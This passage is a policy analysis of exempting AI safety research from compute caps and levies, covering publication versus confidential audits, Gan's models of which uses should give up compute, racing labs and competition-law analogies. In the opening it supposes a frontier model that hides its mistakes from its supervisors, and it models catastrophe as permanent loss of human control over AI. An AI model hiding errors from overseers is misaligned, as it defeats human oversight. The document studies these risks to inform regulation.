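The main weakness is that labs may keep their most relevant models and methods out of published work. Suppose a lab's newest model, unlike its older ones, hides its mistakes from the people supervising it. To study this with compute from the safety floor, the safety team might have to publish code that reveals how the lab built the model. Managers would probably offer the team an older model instead, which might not show the behavior. The lab would then meet its safety floor with honest, public research that misses the problem.

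The AI Futures Project proposes a compromise on this trade-off. Labs would publish all results by default, and all code except categories approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the complete records and would be instructed to make sure any capability progress became public. The regulator would start with a floor of around 5 percent, adjust the rules until the work produced safety progress without too much capability progress, and then raise the floor to perhaps 25 percent.

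The appeals require some of the classification that publication was supposed to avoid, because an auditor who decides whether a lab may withhold a file has to judge whether it contains a capability advance. Auditors would make far fewer of these decisions than under a rule that classifies every job, but they would be deciding the hardest cases. For example, a change to a model's architecture might make the model both easier to monitor and cheaper to run. The lab would then have good reason to withhold code that its competitors have good reason to want.

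The proposal also sets no deadline for publication, so a lab could use a result for months before its competitors saw it. A rule could require the lab to publish a result before using it in any other project, and auditors could check this by searching later jobs for the same code and data.

Labs could also meet the floor by donating compute to safety nonprofits, which would make relabelling harder. But a nonprofit can study a lab's newest models only if the lab grants access, and without access its research has the same problem of relevance. The regulator would also need rules on who counts as independent, or a lab could donate only to groups working on problems useful to its products. A quarter of a large lab's compute is probably much more than today's nonprofits could use well, so donation would work better as one way of meeting the floor than as the only way.

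### Auditors who verify purpose and estimate gains

Under the AI Futures Project's alternative, outside auditors would verify the purpose of the work and estimate its capability gains, so a lab could keep its research secret. Safety teams could then work on the newest models with production code without competitors learning anything from the results.

This option is much more demanding for auditors. Suppose a safety project finds a way of filtering training data that reduces the compute needed for a given result by 2 percent. The finding is worth about a tenth of a unit to a lab with 5 units of capability research, and a full unit to a lab with 50. If the filter works only on small models, it is worth nothing to either lab, and the auditor may need an expensive training run to find out.

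A recent audit by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, shows how much an outside assessor can learn with good access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

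Even so, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained quite uncertain. METR was assessing the pace of a whole company. An auditor estimating the capability gains from exempt work would have a harder task, because they would have to attribute part of that pace to particular safety projects and predict gains the lab had not yet realized.

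The public also has to take much of the audit on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, although METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

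His second reason also applies to compulsory publication, which could give every lab such a roadmap. AI auditors might reduce the secrecy problem because, as the AI Futures Project notes, a lab can shut them down and wipe their memories after an inspection. People would still need to check the auditors' judgments.

Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. They would monitor measurements such as the share of compute used for safety research. This could provide the first practical evidence on whether outsiders agree with a lab, or with one another, about which jobs are safety research. The evaluators could classify the same random sample of jobs separately, without seeing the lab's labels. If they often disagreed, a regulator would have little reason to base a large exemption on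 their judgment.

Publication and confidential audits suit different research. Work on older or openly available models reveals few secrets, so labs can publish it, and auditors need not decide whether it qualifies for the exemption. Labs would hold back experiments on the newest models, so these are better suited to a confidential audit. A regulator could require publication for most exempt compute and leave a small confidential allowance, perhaps 5 percent of a lab's compute, for experiments that need frontier models. If auditors misjudged every project in that allowance, 5 percentage points of the lab's compute would go to capability work, the same loss that the AI Futures Project would tolerate from its initial floor.

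## Whether customers or capability research give up the compute

A lab that wants to do more safety research has to take the compute from something else, at least in the short run, because AI companies order most of their chips long before they use them. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic ties its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. The company can rent more at short notice, but usually at a higher price per unit.

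The lab in the earlier example uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. To raise safety research to 15 percent, it could cut the customers' share to 35 percent or capability research to 40 percent. Under a safety compute floor, or a levy that exempts safety research, the lab chooses which to cut. A minimum share for customers would require the lab to take the compute from capability research.

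Under a cap with no exemption, each extra unit of compute for safety research displaces a unit of capability research. An exemption lets the lab take that compute from customers instead.

Drafters have paid little attention to whether compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Gan notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, sets no amount of compute for safety research and does not specify which use should give it up. Gan's paper compares the two sources by how much taking compute from each lowers the risk of catastrophe for a given loss of service to customers.

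### The regulator's problem

The catastrophe in Gan's model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. It can happen during the takeoff period, which runs from when AI automates software engineering to when it surpasses top human experts. A regulator divides one lab's compute to minimize the chance of this catastrophe, within two limits.

One limit is that customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during an 18-month takeoff at full speed, or about two months' worth. The other is that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, which represents the risk that a rival could overtake the lab. The delay limit rules out some proposals. By Gan's formulas, the AI Futures Project's split, which leaves 5 percent for capability research, would make the lab finish about 15 months late, or about 10 months late with a spillover rate of 0.2.

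Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces all later danger:

λ = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

Here λ is the chance per month of a catastrophe, if none has happened yet. The term h is the risk of having AI at the current level for a month, and k is the risk of each step up in capability. The pace is the number of steps per month. Adding up λ over the takeoff period gives H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

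When safety research gets 5 percent of compute, S grows by about 0.086 a month, which halves the danger in eight months. Raising the share to 14.8 percent makes S grow only 36 percent faster, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of the share.

Slowing capability research gives S more time to grow before each new capability level arrives, but it also keeps the lab at each level for longer, which adds risk from h. In Gan's baseline, the extra knowledge reduces the danger by more than five times as much as the longer exposure increases it. If safety research produced less than about a sixth as much knowledge as in the baseline, slowing capability research would reduce the danger less than taking the same compute from customers.

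### What each source costs

If all the extra compute for safety research comes from customers' share, capability research stays at 50 percent and no model is delayed. The limit on lost services then allows a constant safety share of 14.8 percent, which leaves customers with 35.2 percent. They lose 22 percent of their compute but only 11.5 percent of the value of their services, because Gan assumes that value grows with the square root of compute. The modelled probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57.7 percent.

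If the regulator wants one more percentage point of compute for safety research, taking it from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by about three days. After that period, the lab no longer needs compute for capability research, so the harm from the delay depends on how much of the freed compute customers can use. If they can use all of it at once, their share jumps from 45 to 95 percent, and the delay postpones that jump. If they can't use any of it, their share stays at 45 percent, and the delay only makes them wait for better models.

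The table converts Gan's figures into percentages of takeoff-period services and points of catastrophe probability.

| Effect of one more point of safety compute | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research, customers get 95% afterwards | Taken from capability research, customers get 45% afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | None | 0.11 months | 0.11 months |
| Customer services lost | 1.3% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
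| Fall in catastrophe probability | 1.4 points | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Fall for each 1% of services lost | 1.1 points | 0.8 points | 1.5 points |

Taking compute from capability research reduces the risk more in both cases, since slowing that research gives safety knowledge more time. But when customers could use the freed compute, the delay hurts them so much that they lose less if the compute is taken from them directly. The break-even point, which Gan calls the funding threshold, is reached when customers will get 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff period. Above that share, taking the extra safety compute from customers causes a smaller loss than taking it from capability research. Below it, the reverse is true.

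The threshold applies only to the next unit of safety compute at this allocation. When customers can't use the freed compute, nearly all the extra safety compute in the best constant split comes from capability research. Capability research gets 40.7 percent, safety research 14.3 percent and customers 45 percent. The probability of catastrophe is then 54.8 percent, about three points lower than when customers give up the compute, and the lab finishes just over a month late.

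### Spending the safety compute early

Changing when the lab uses its safety compute helps more than changing where that compute comes from. Gan lets the safety share vary over the takeoff period, while all of the safety compute still comes from customers and they lose the same total amount of service. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and gradually returns to 5 percent. It cuts the probability of catastrophe to 51.0 percent, compared with 57.7 percent for a constant share. A lab would get most of this reduction by changing the share only once. If it put 25.8 percent of compute into safety research at first and later dropped to 5 percent, the probability would be 52.1 percent.

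It helps to use compute for safety research early, because the findings can reduce only the danger that comes after them. Customers also lose less early on, when models are weaker and the lab has fewer chips to serve them with.

However, "early" covers most of the takeoff period. The shares change only once, when the lab is 30 percent of the way through the capability range, and by Gan's formulas a lab at full speed takes about 12 of its 18 months to get that far. Progress then speeds up, and the second half of the range, which carries three quarters of the risk, takes only the last three months, so safety research that starts in those months is mostly too late.

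This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's plan to start the safety compute floor low and raise it later. That plan guards against misuse, which can't happen in Gan's model because the regulator sees exactly how the lab uses its compute. A regulator could satisfy both concerns by testing the rules well before the takeoff period.

When the lab can vary its safety share, also taking compute from capability research adds little at this budget. Doing so lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.002 points if customers can use all the freed compute and by 0.9 points if they can use none.

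### Where the risk figures come from

The starting probability of 75 percent is the AI Futures Project's judgment. It comes from a worked example in which the risk falls to 40 percent if labs must make a convincing case for safety before proceeding. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period would have the same effect, and uses that assumption to calculate how productive safety research is. If the pause cut the risk to 50 percent instead of 40, the best early schedule would leave the risk at 58.1 percent instead of 51.0.

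The funding threshold depends much less on these judgments. With a starting probability of 25 percent, customer-funded safety research cuts the risk to 16.3 percent at a constant share, or to 13.8 percent if the lab spends early. The threshold is still 63.5 percent. It stays between 61.8 and 65.3 percent when Gan varies the effect of the pause and how the risk is spread over the takeoff period. The comparison between sources is therefore more reliable than the risk figures.

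These results all come from one preprint, dated November 2026. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and reports checking all of its output. Gan searched for the best schedules numerically and doesn't claim to have proved that the ones found are optimal.

### What reverses the answer

After the takeoff period, customers get between their starting share of compute and 95 percent. If the threshold is above that range, taking compute from capability research loses less value than taking it from customers, however much compute customers can use. If the threshold is below the range, taking compute from customers always loses less. Gan's results show that several assumptions can move the threshold outside the range.

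| Assumption | Threshold | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5% | Depends on customers' later share |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute, not 50% | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Capability research starts with 35% | 46.6% | Customers |
| Progress responds less to compute (exponent of 0.3, not 0.5) | 98.2% | Capability research |
| Progress rises in proportion to compute (exponent of 1) | 41.1% | Customers |
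| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, not half | 116.0% | Capability research |
| The value of customer services levels off faster (exponent of 0.25, not 0.5) | 239.9% | Capability research |
| The value of customer services levels off more slowly (exponent of 0.75) | 42.9% | Customers |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of their services, not 11.5% | 106.5% | Capability research |
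| The takeoff period lasts 36 months, not 18 | 60.9% | Depends on customers' later share |

Taking compute from capability research is more attractive when research has a large share, because each percentage point taken is then a smaller fraction of research compute and causes less delay. With the other assumptions at their baseline values, capability research is always the cheaper source if it starts with more than 64 percent of compute, and customers are always cheaper if it starts with less than 42 percent.

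Who should give up compute also depends on the size of the safety program. As customers give up compute, each further unit they lose harms them more. Once they have supplied a safety share of 28 percent and have 22 percent left, the next unit should come from capability research, even if they could use all the freed compute later. A 25 percent floor supplied entirely from customers' compute would be close to that point.

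Of these assumptions, the value of customer services is the hardest to settle. Estimates that Gan cites suggest that when the price of using language models falls by 1 percent, customers buy only slightly more than 1 percent more. Gan takes this to mean that extra compute is worth little to customers who already have a lot of it, which would put the threshold in the tens of thousands of percent. But these are short-run estimates, and customers may respond more strongly if they have time to build products around cheap AI. The evidence somewhat favors taking compute from capability research, but it doesn't measure what an extra unit is worth to customers over a whole takeoff period.

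### How much compute Anthropic's customers use

Anthropic's accounts are the best public evidence on whether a real lab is above the 64 percent mark. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that $2.38 billion of this, at most 27 percent of compute spending, went to serving paying customers. Gan concludes from these accounts that extra safety compute should come from capability research.

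But the 73 percent covers more than capability research. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost up to $640 million, which would leave at least 66 percent. That remainder includes safety research and Anthropic's everyday use of its own models. If paying customers took the full 27 percent and safety research took 6 percent of research compute, the share Business Today reported for one week in July, then capability research and internal use together accounted for between 62 and 69 percent of compute, depending on the cost of free access. The accounts don't show how much of that was internal use.

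Anthropic may therefore be on either side of 64 percent. If customers could use all the compute freed by ending capability research, it would make little difference which source a lab near that mark chose. The choice would matter far more if customers could use none of it. With a research share of 65 percent, letting the regulator cut compute for capability research as well as for customers would then lower the probability of catastrophe by another 8.5 percentage points.

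Anthropic's filing contains evidence for both possibilities. The company's unmet demand suggests that customers would quickly use any compute that became free. But the company also warns investors that it could end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. This might happen to hardware built for training once training ends.

The shares also change quickly. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025, leaving at least 62 percent for everything else. Epoch AI used reported projections for that year to estimate $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for inference, which makes research 60 percent of the combined total. Anthropic expects its compute figures to shift if labs coordinate to slow down, so a regulator who based a rule on this year's shares might soon have to revise it.

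Comparing labs is harder still because they account differently for the compute used to serve customers. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to the labs' models. Anthropic pays for the compute used in those sales, but before 2026 OpenAI did not, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's estimated research share of about half in 2025 would have been lower under Anthropic's method. Some of this cloud compute may be outside the lab's control, in which case the lab could not move it to safety research even if a regulator decided that customers should give up compute.

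### Setting a rule before spillover is known

A regulator would probably have to fix the shares before knowing how well safety research works. Gan tests this with 13 versions of the model, which differ in how productive safety research is, whether its lessons carry over to stronger models, whether it benefits from the lab's growing stock of chips, whether it also advances capability, and whether danger continues after the takeoff period.

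The regulator must choose one constant split of compute that stays within both limits in all 13 versions. For each possible split, Gan calculates how much higher the probability of catastrophe is in each version than it would be under the best split for a regulator who knew that version was true. The regulator chooses the split that makes the largest of these gaps as small as possible. If customers can later use all the freed compute, that split is 50 percent for capability research, 14.5 percent for safety research and 35.5 percent for customers.

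In the ten versions without spillover, the regulator loses nothing by choosing in advance. Even if customers can't use the freed compute, the loss is at most 0.15 points. The value of safety research varies between versions, but the best feasible split hardly changes.

Spillover makes a regulator's lack of information more harmful. With a spillover rate of 0.2 added to the baseline, the probability of catastrophe is 58.7 percent under the fixed split, while an informed regulator could lower it to 53.2 percent. The largest gap is 5.9 points, in a version where safety research also becomes more productive as the lab adds chips.

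These gaps of five or six points come from what the regulator doesn't know, and do not mean that spillover itself raises the risk by that much. Spillover brings better models to customers sooner, which by Gan's formulas makes up for roughly a third of the services they lose under the fixed split. A regulator who doesn't know this has to assume that there is no such benefit, and so moves less compute from customers to safety research than the limit would allow.

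This reasoning counts faster progress as a gain for customers. A regulator that sets a pacing rule may see it as a harm, since the rule is meant to slow progress, and might respond to spillover by exempting less safety research instead of more. Either kind of regulator would still benefit from knowing whether spillover exists. In Gan's exercise, knowing this reduces the largest gap from 5.9 points to zero, while knowing whether safety research is weak doesn't reduce it at all. Gan unrealistically assumes that the regulator could get either answer free and without error.

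The fixed split can be unsafe even when the gap is small. If danger continued at full strength after the takeoff period, the same split would leave a 99 percent probability of catastrophe, and the best alternative in Gan's search would do no better.

### What a company would choose

The lab in Gan's model does whatever the regulator decides. If an exemption didn't specify whether the compute must come from customers or capability research, a real company would follow its own interests. Anthropic's filing gives some idea of those interests. The company calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" and sells less compute than its customers want to buy. Gan infers that Anthropic values using a unit of compute for research more than the revenue from selling it.

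If so, the company would probably take extra safety compute from customers. Under Gan's reading of its accounts, the compute should come from capability research instead. The company might also prefer to add no safety research. It earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and Hindustan Times reports that it made its first operating profit in the second quarter. Gan measures customers' losses with a service index rather than in money, so the model leaves out what the company would lose by serving them less.

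A regulator who wants the compute to come from a particular source therefore has to write that into the rule. Under a cap, it could partly exempt safety research by counting each unit as half a unit. A lab at the cap that added 10 units of safety research would then have to give up 5 units of capability research, and the other 5 could come from customers. This would also halve what labs gain by relabelling capability research as safety research, but a lab that cares mostly about capability would have to give up some capability research to do more safety research. Such a lab might leave the exemption unused unless the regulator also required a minimum amount of safety compute.

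## Effects on competition and market share

A lab may want a safety research exemption for commercial reasons, since exempt work can make its products easier to sell and keep its chips and researchers ready for when the pacing rule ends. No government has yet granted such an exemption, so nobody has measured these effects. The evidence comes from reasoning about how the companies operate, three economic models of competing labs, and laws in other fields that limit research exemptions when they harm competitors.

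### What a company gains from exempt work

Suppose two labs have both reached a cap on capability research, and one uses 20 exempt units of compute to stop its coding agent from deleting customers' files. This is real safety research, and customers will pay for the result. The cap makes this advantage more valuable than usual, because neither lab can pull ahead by training a stronger model. Government and business buyers tend to be more risk averse, according to CNAS (2026), a think tank, while consumers often know too little about a product to judge its safety, so a lab that sells mainly to businesses would probably gain more sales from this work than one with a popular free chatbot.

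A more reliable agent benefits customers as well as the lab that sells it, so the lab's extra sales are a poor reason to refuse the exemption. Those sales become a competition problem if only some labs have the compute needed to win them.

An exemption can also help a lab expand capability research quickly once a cap ends. Without an exemption, a lab that has to cut capability research from 50 units of compute to 25 might sell the other 25 to customers on long contracts and lay off some researchers. With an exemption, it can use those chips and researchers for safety experiments, then double its capability compute almost at once when the cap ends. A competitor that sold its spare compute has to wait for contracts to expire and then hire staff. The AI Futures Project warns that international agreements carry a similar danger, because a large stock of compute outside capability research could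 produce a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed.

Company size also matters. The table compares two labs under a rule that exempts 5 percent of compute and requires an audit assumed to cost $20 million a year. The larger lab's budget is about twice what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026.

| | Large lab | Small lab |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly compute budget | $18 billion | $200 million |
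| Exempt compute at 5 percent | $900 million | $10 million |
| Yearly audit cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| Audit cost as a share of compute budget | 0.1% | 10% |

The small lab would pay $20 million to exempt $10 million of compute, so it would do better not to use the exemption. The large lab would pay the same fee to exempt 90 times as much compute. Both labs can exempt the same percentage of their compute, but some experiments need a minimum number of chips, and only the large lab may have enough exempt compute to run them.

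Most small companies would fall below the threshold of any pacing rule and wouldn't need an exemption. The burden would fall on the smallest labs above the threshold. A regulator could pay for their audits, or give every lab a fixed amount of exempt compute plus a percentage. The fixed amount would need to apply to a whole corporate group; otherwise, a large company could claim it several times through subsidiaries. There is still a good safety argument for giving large labs more exempt compute, because they have the models that most need study.

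### Prices under a minimum share for customers

A rule that sends more compute to customers could lower prices for everyone or move customers from one lab to another. Suppose Lab A and Lab B each have 100 units of compute. Lab A uses 27 units to serve customers and Lab B uses 60, and a regulator then requires each lab to use at least 70 for that purpose.

The total supply would rise by 61 percent, from 87 units to 140. According to the demand estimates in Gan's allocation paper, prices would have to fall by more than a third before customers bought all the extra supply, and the labs' combined revenue would barely grow. Lab A's share of the compute that serves customers would rise from 31 to 50 percent, even though its models had not improved. The rule would favor Lab A because it had previously spent more on research.

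These figures are calculated for hypothetical labs, and real prices could fall by less. Anthropic, for example, has unmet demand and could sell some of the extra capacity at today's prices. Software companies that buy access to the labs' models would gain from lower prices. Smaller companies that rent chips to run freely available models would lose, because they would compete with labs that the law forces to sell.

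An exemption that leaves safety research out of the total reduces the effect. If each lab in the example puts 25 units into safety research, the minimum each must sell drops from 70 units to 52.5. Lab B already sells more than that, so only Lab A has to sell more. Supply then rises by 29 percent instead of 61 percent.

### Three labs in a race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the takeoff model from the allocation paper to three competing labs. Each lab chooses a constant share of compute for capability research, keeps 5 percent in safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. At the end of the takeoff period, every surviving lab has some value as a business, and one of them also wins a commercial prize. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three.

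A lab deciding whether to slow down compares the danger that a month's delay would remove with what the month would cost it. Let V be the fall in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. A racing lab accepts the delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is Nr instead of r because each lab counts only its own third of the hazard from its research. The second term is the value of taking the prize from the others. With Gan's numbers the terms are 0.75 and 7.5 percent, so a racing lab requires cumulative hazard to fall by about 8.3 percentage points for each month it gives up. A shared rule that maximizes the three labs' joint payoff requires only V ≥ r, or 0.25 percent, because one of the labs will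 win the prize however fast they all go.

| Case | Compute in capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

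The numbers in the top row are inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project's worked example and set κ so that racing labs would choose to spend half their compute on capability research. The model therefore estimates how much slower the same labs would want to go if a rule bound them all, not how fast real labs will go. In the model, labs bound by such a rule would choose to spend 0.06 percent of their compute on capability research, which is close to stopping.

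In Gan's model, if every lab has to raise its safety share of compute from 5 to 25 percent and the race continues, the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 53.6 percent. Gan's formulas imply that it would have fallen to about 46 percent if the labs had kept capability research at 50 percent of compute. Instead, they raise capability research to 75 percent, because safer development makes a month's delay less valuable to them. That leaves no compute for customers, which no real company would accept. The labs in the model accept it because their payoff includes no revenue during the takeoff period, so the model may exaggerate how much of the safety benefit labs would offset by doing more capability research.

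The same thing happens if safety research becomes more productive. When each month of it yields 25 percent more knowledge, the probability of catastrophe would be 63 percent if labs kept their old pace. But they raise capability research to 61 percent of compute, and the probability ends up at 66 percent. Across the cases Gan tested with more productive safety research, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. Labs also race harder when safety research is less productive. At three quarters of the baseline productivity, they put 95 percent of their compute into capability research, and the probability rises to 89 percent. Delay is most valuable to a racing lab near the baseline productivity, so a change in either direction speeds up the race.

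When labs put 25 percent into safety research, a common rule on capability research lowers the probability to 4.1 percent. Nearly all of the rule's advantage over the safety floor comes from allowing the labs almost unlimited time, which a country with foreign rivals may not have. The table adds a case that Gan doesn't report, in which every lab puts 25 percent into safety research and 7.7 percent into capability research, and so arrives 12 months late. The figure for this case comes from Gan's formulas and assumes no capability spillover.

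| Rule on capability research | 5% safety research | 25% safety research |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the labs race | 75% | 53.6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 47% | about 16% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 6% | 4.1% |

When delay is scarce, the safety floor and the cap work much better together than either does alone. This supports exempting safety research from a binding cap, since labs can't respond by racing faster. It gives much less support to a safety floor or tax break that leaves capability research unrestricted.

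One lab acting alone does little to reduce risk. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the industry gets 27 percent of the risk reduction it would get if the same limit applied to all three labs.

The model's contest also gives a rough estimate of the value of spillover. A lab with 5 percent of its compute in capability research and 25 percent in safety research finishes in about 28 months if the spillover rate is 0.2, and in about 33 months if it is zero. If one lab gets the spillover and keeps it secret, and its two rivals get none, its five-month lead raises its chance of winning the prize from 33 to 42 percent. An honest safety program could therefore be quite valuable to the company that runs it, although the size of the gain depends on the assumed spillover rate and on a value of κ that nobody has measured.

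The results also depend on the starting risk. If full speed carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the gap between racing and a common rule would shrink from 69 percentage points to 21. If the takeoff period lasted less than about 13 months, no value of κ would lead labs to put half their compute into capability research.

### Publishing every finding

Full publication removes the reason to race in Gan's model. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all of them work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. Each lab's research also raises the danger at every other lab, so a lab that speeds up faces all the danger it adds. The condition for slowing down is then V ≥ r, the same as under a common rule, but no regulator has to set each lab's share of compute.

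This is a much stronger policy than publishing only exempt safety research, because a lab that publishes all its exempt work can still keep its ordinary capability research secret and try to win the race with the rest of its compute. Delays also weaken the effect, since labs that publish six months late each keep a six-month head start on whatever they find.

Gan's model also leaves out what labs learn from one another. In the model, three labs that each put 10 percent of compute into shared research advance no faster than one lab doing so alone. Real labs would avoid repeating each other's experiments and combine their discoveries. They might then do less research if they could choose the amount, but if a floor fixed the amount, pooling their findings would speed them all up.

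Foreign labs can read published findings too, and a domestic pacing rule doesn't bind them. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from American algorithms and from training on the outputs of American models. A pause would cut off part of that supply, and publishing exempt research would restore some of it. Each month that foreign labs gained would take a month off a slowdown that the group thinks can last only about a year.

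For this reason the group would require American labs to publish only their safety research, and would have all AI research published only under an international agreement. But secrecy protects the lead only if the labs can keep their findings from being stolen, and the AI Futures Project also says that American companies are far from being able to keep out spies working for a foreign government. If China would steal the findings anyway, publishing them gives away less of the lead, and a slowdown that gave the labs time to improve their security might even lengthen it.

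Foreign companies may also gain customers. If American labs have to stop improving their models while foreign labs continue, some customers will eventually switch. The required minimum for customers would delay this by making American models cheaper. Nobody has estimated how long low prices could make up for older technology.

### Cheaper compute and the number of labs

An exemption from a levy makes some compute cheaper. Whether cheap compute makes AI safer depends on how hard it is to keep stronger systems safe, according to a model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Each lab divides its compute between performance, p, and safety, s, the odds that it avoids a disaster:

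p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the compute used for performance and safety, and A and B measure how productive the lab is. The exponents α and β describe how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a lab doubles both kinds of compute, s, the odds of avoiding disaster, changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at one half, the odds rise by 19 percent if θ is 0.5 and fall by 16 percent if θ is 1.5.

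Raising the price of compute makes identical labs safer only when θ is greater than α/β, so a levy on all compute would help in that case and do harm otherwise. θ could be low or even negative where customers refuse to buy unsafe products, as they might with self-driving cars.

Jensen and colleagues also consider discounting compute for a single lab. If θ is not too low, a small discount reduces safety because it intensifies the race. Under the same condition, a very large discount makes disaster unlikely because the other labs can no longer compete and the favored lab is free to be careful. They found this pattern by solving the model for many sets of numbers and did not prove it in general. The pattern also depends on the prize having a fixed size. A lab that wanted the most powerful AI for its own sake might keep pushing ahead after its rivals had given up.

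The modeled discount applies to all of a lab's compute, so the model doesn't cover an exemption used as intended, which makes only safety research cheaper. But a lab that relabels capability research as safety research turns its exemption into a general discount. If the rule gives the largest lab the most exempt compute, that discount will also be uneven across labs, and probably much too small to end the race.

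In Jensen and colleagues' model, giving cheap compute to a somewhat more safety-conscious lab often reduces safety, because its rival cuts corners to keep up. When the trade-off between safety and performance is fairly strong, helping the more productive lab is better than helping the less productive one. When the trade-off is very strong, the best choice in the case they illustrate is to help neither.

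The effect of extra resources may also depend on how many labs are racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it toward speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but whether the added resources raise or lower safety depends on whether the number of firms exceeds a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off, because a disaster caused by a rival would hurt them anyway. With few firms, more resources can leave room for both safety and speed, according to the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy's account of the paper (2026).

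If that model is right, the same exemption could help in an industry with two or three labs but do harm in one with ten. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are also more hopeful than Gan about the effect of a single careful lab, since their school's account suggests that rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the prize, and at the baseline values slight restraint by one lab barely affects the others.

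These results put safety at odds with ordinary competition policy. A competition authority would see an audit cost high enough to drive out the third lab as a barrier to entry. In Gan's model, driving out that lab would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. This is a weak reason to welcome the barrier, because the model does not reassign the departing lab's compute, while in practice the surviving labs might rent its chips and hire its staff. With fewer competitors, the survivors would also charge higher prices and have more influence over the regulator. If lawmakers want fewer labs in the race, they should state that in the rule rather than rely on audit fees to bring it about.

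### Two ways to join a purpose to an effects test

Some research exemptions in competition and trade law depend on market effects as well as purpose. European law bans agreements between companies that restrict competition, but *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023) exempts certain joint research and development agreements. Mondaq's *The new block exemption regulation and horizontal guidelines on research development agreements* explains that competing companies qualify only if their combined market share is at most 25 percent. They must meet this limit when they make the agreement. The exemption lasts for the research project and, if the companies exploit the results together, for seven years after the resulting product first goes on sale.

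The European Commission set the 25 percent market share limit because it presumes that below a certain level of market power, the benefits of joint research usually outweigh the harm to competition. Companies above the limit may still cooperate, but they must justify their own agreement instead of relying on the general exemption.

World trade law once exempted some research subsidies from challenge but provided a remedy if they caused serious harm. The WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* (1994) normally lets a country act against foreign subsidies that hurt its industry. The harm can include lost exports, according to the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*. Article 8 protected government aid for research from such action if it covered no more than 75 percent of the cost of industrial research, or 50 percent of the cost of early development work. Under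 Article 9, if an aid program still did serious and hard-to-repair damage to another country's industry, a WTO committee could recommend changes to the program and, if the government ignored them, authorize countermeasures in proportion to the harm. Both articles lapsed at the end of 1999 because the members did not agree to extend them.

To see how the designs differ, suppose Lab B has 15 percent of the market for business AI models and Lab C has 5 percent. Together they use exempt compute to build a monitor that catches an AI agent's mistakes before they reach the customer. Lab D, a competitor, has no similar monitor, and its share falls from 20 to 12 percent within a year.

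Under the European design, the project qualifies from the start because B and C have a combined market share of 20 percent, and it stays exempt while the research continues, whatever later happens to D. If C had worked with a market leader that had a 35 percent share, the project would not have qualified for the automatic exemption, however valuable the monitor. The limit is easy to apply once the regulator has defined the market, but AI markets are difficult to define. B might have 15 percent of all business sales but 40 percent of coding agent sales. When sales are a poor guide, the European rule also allows regulators to consider research spending, and an AI regulator could count compute.

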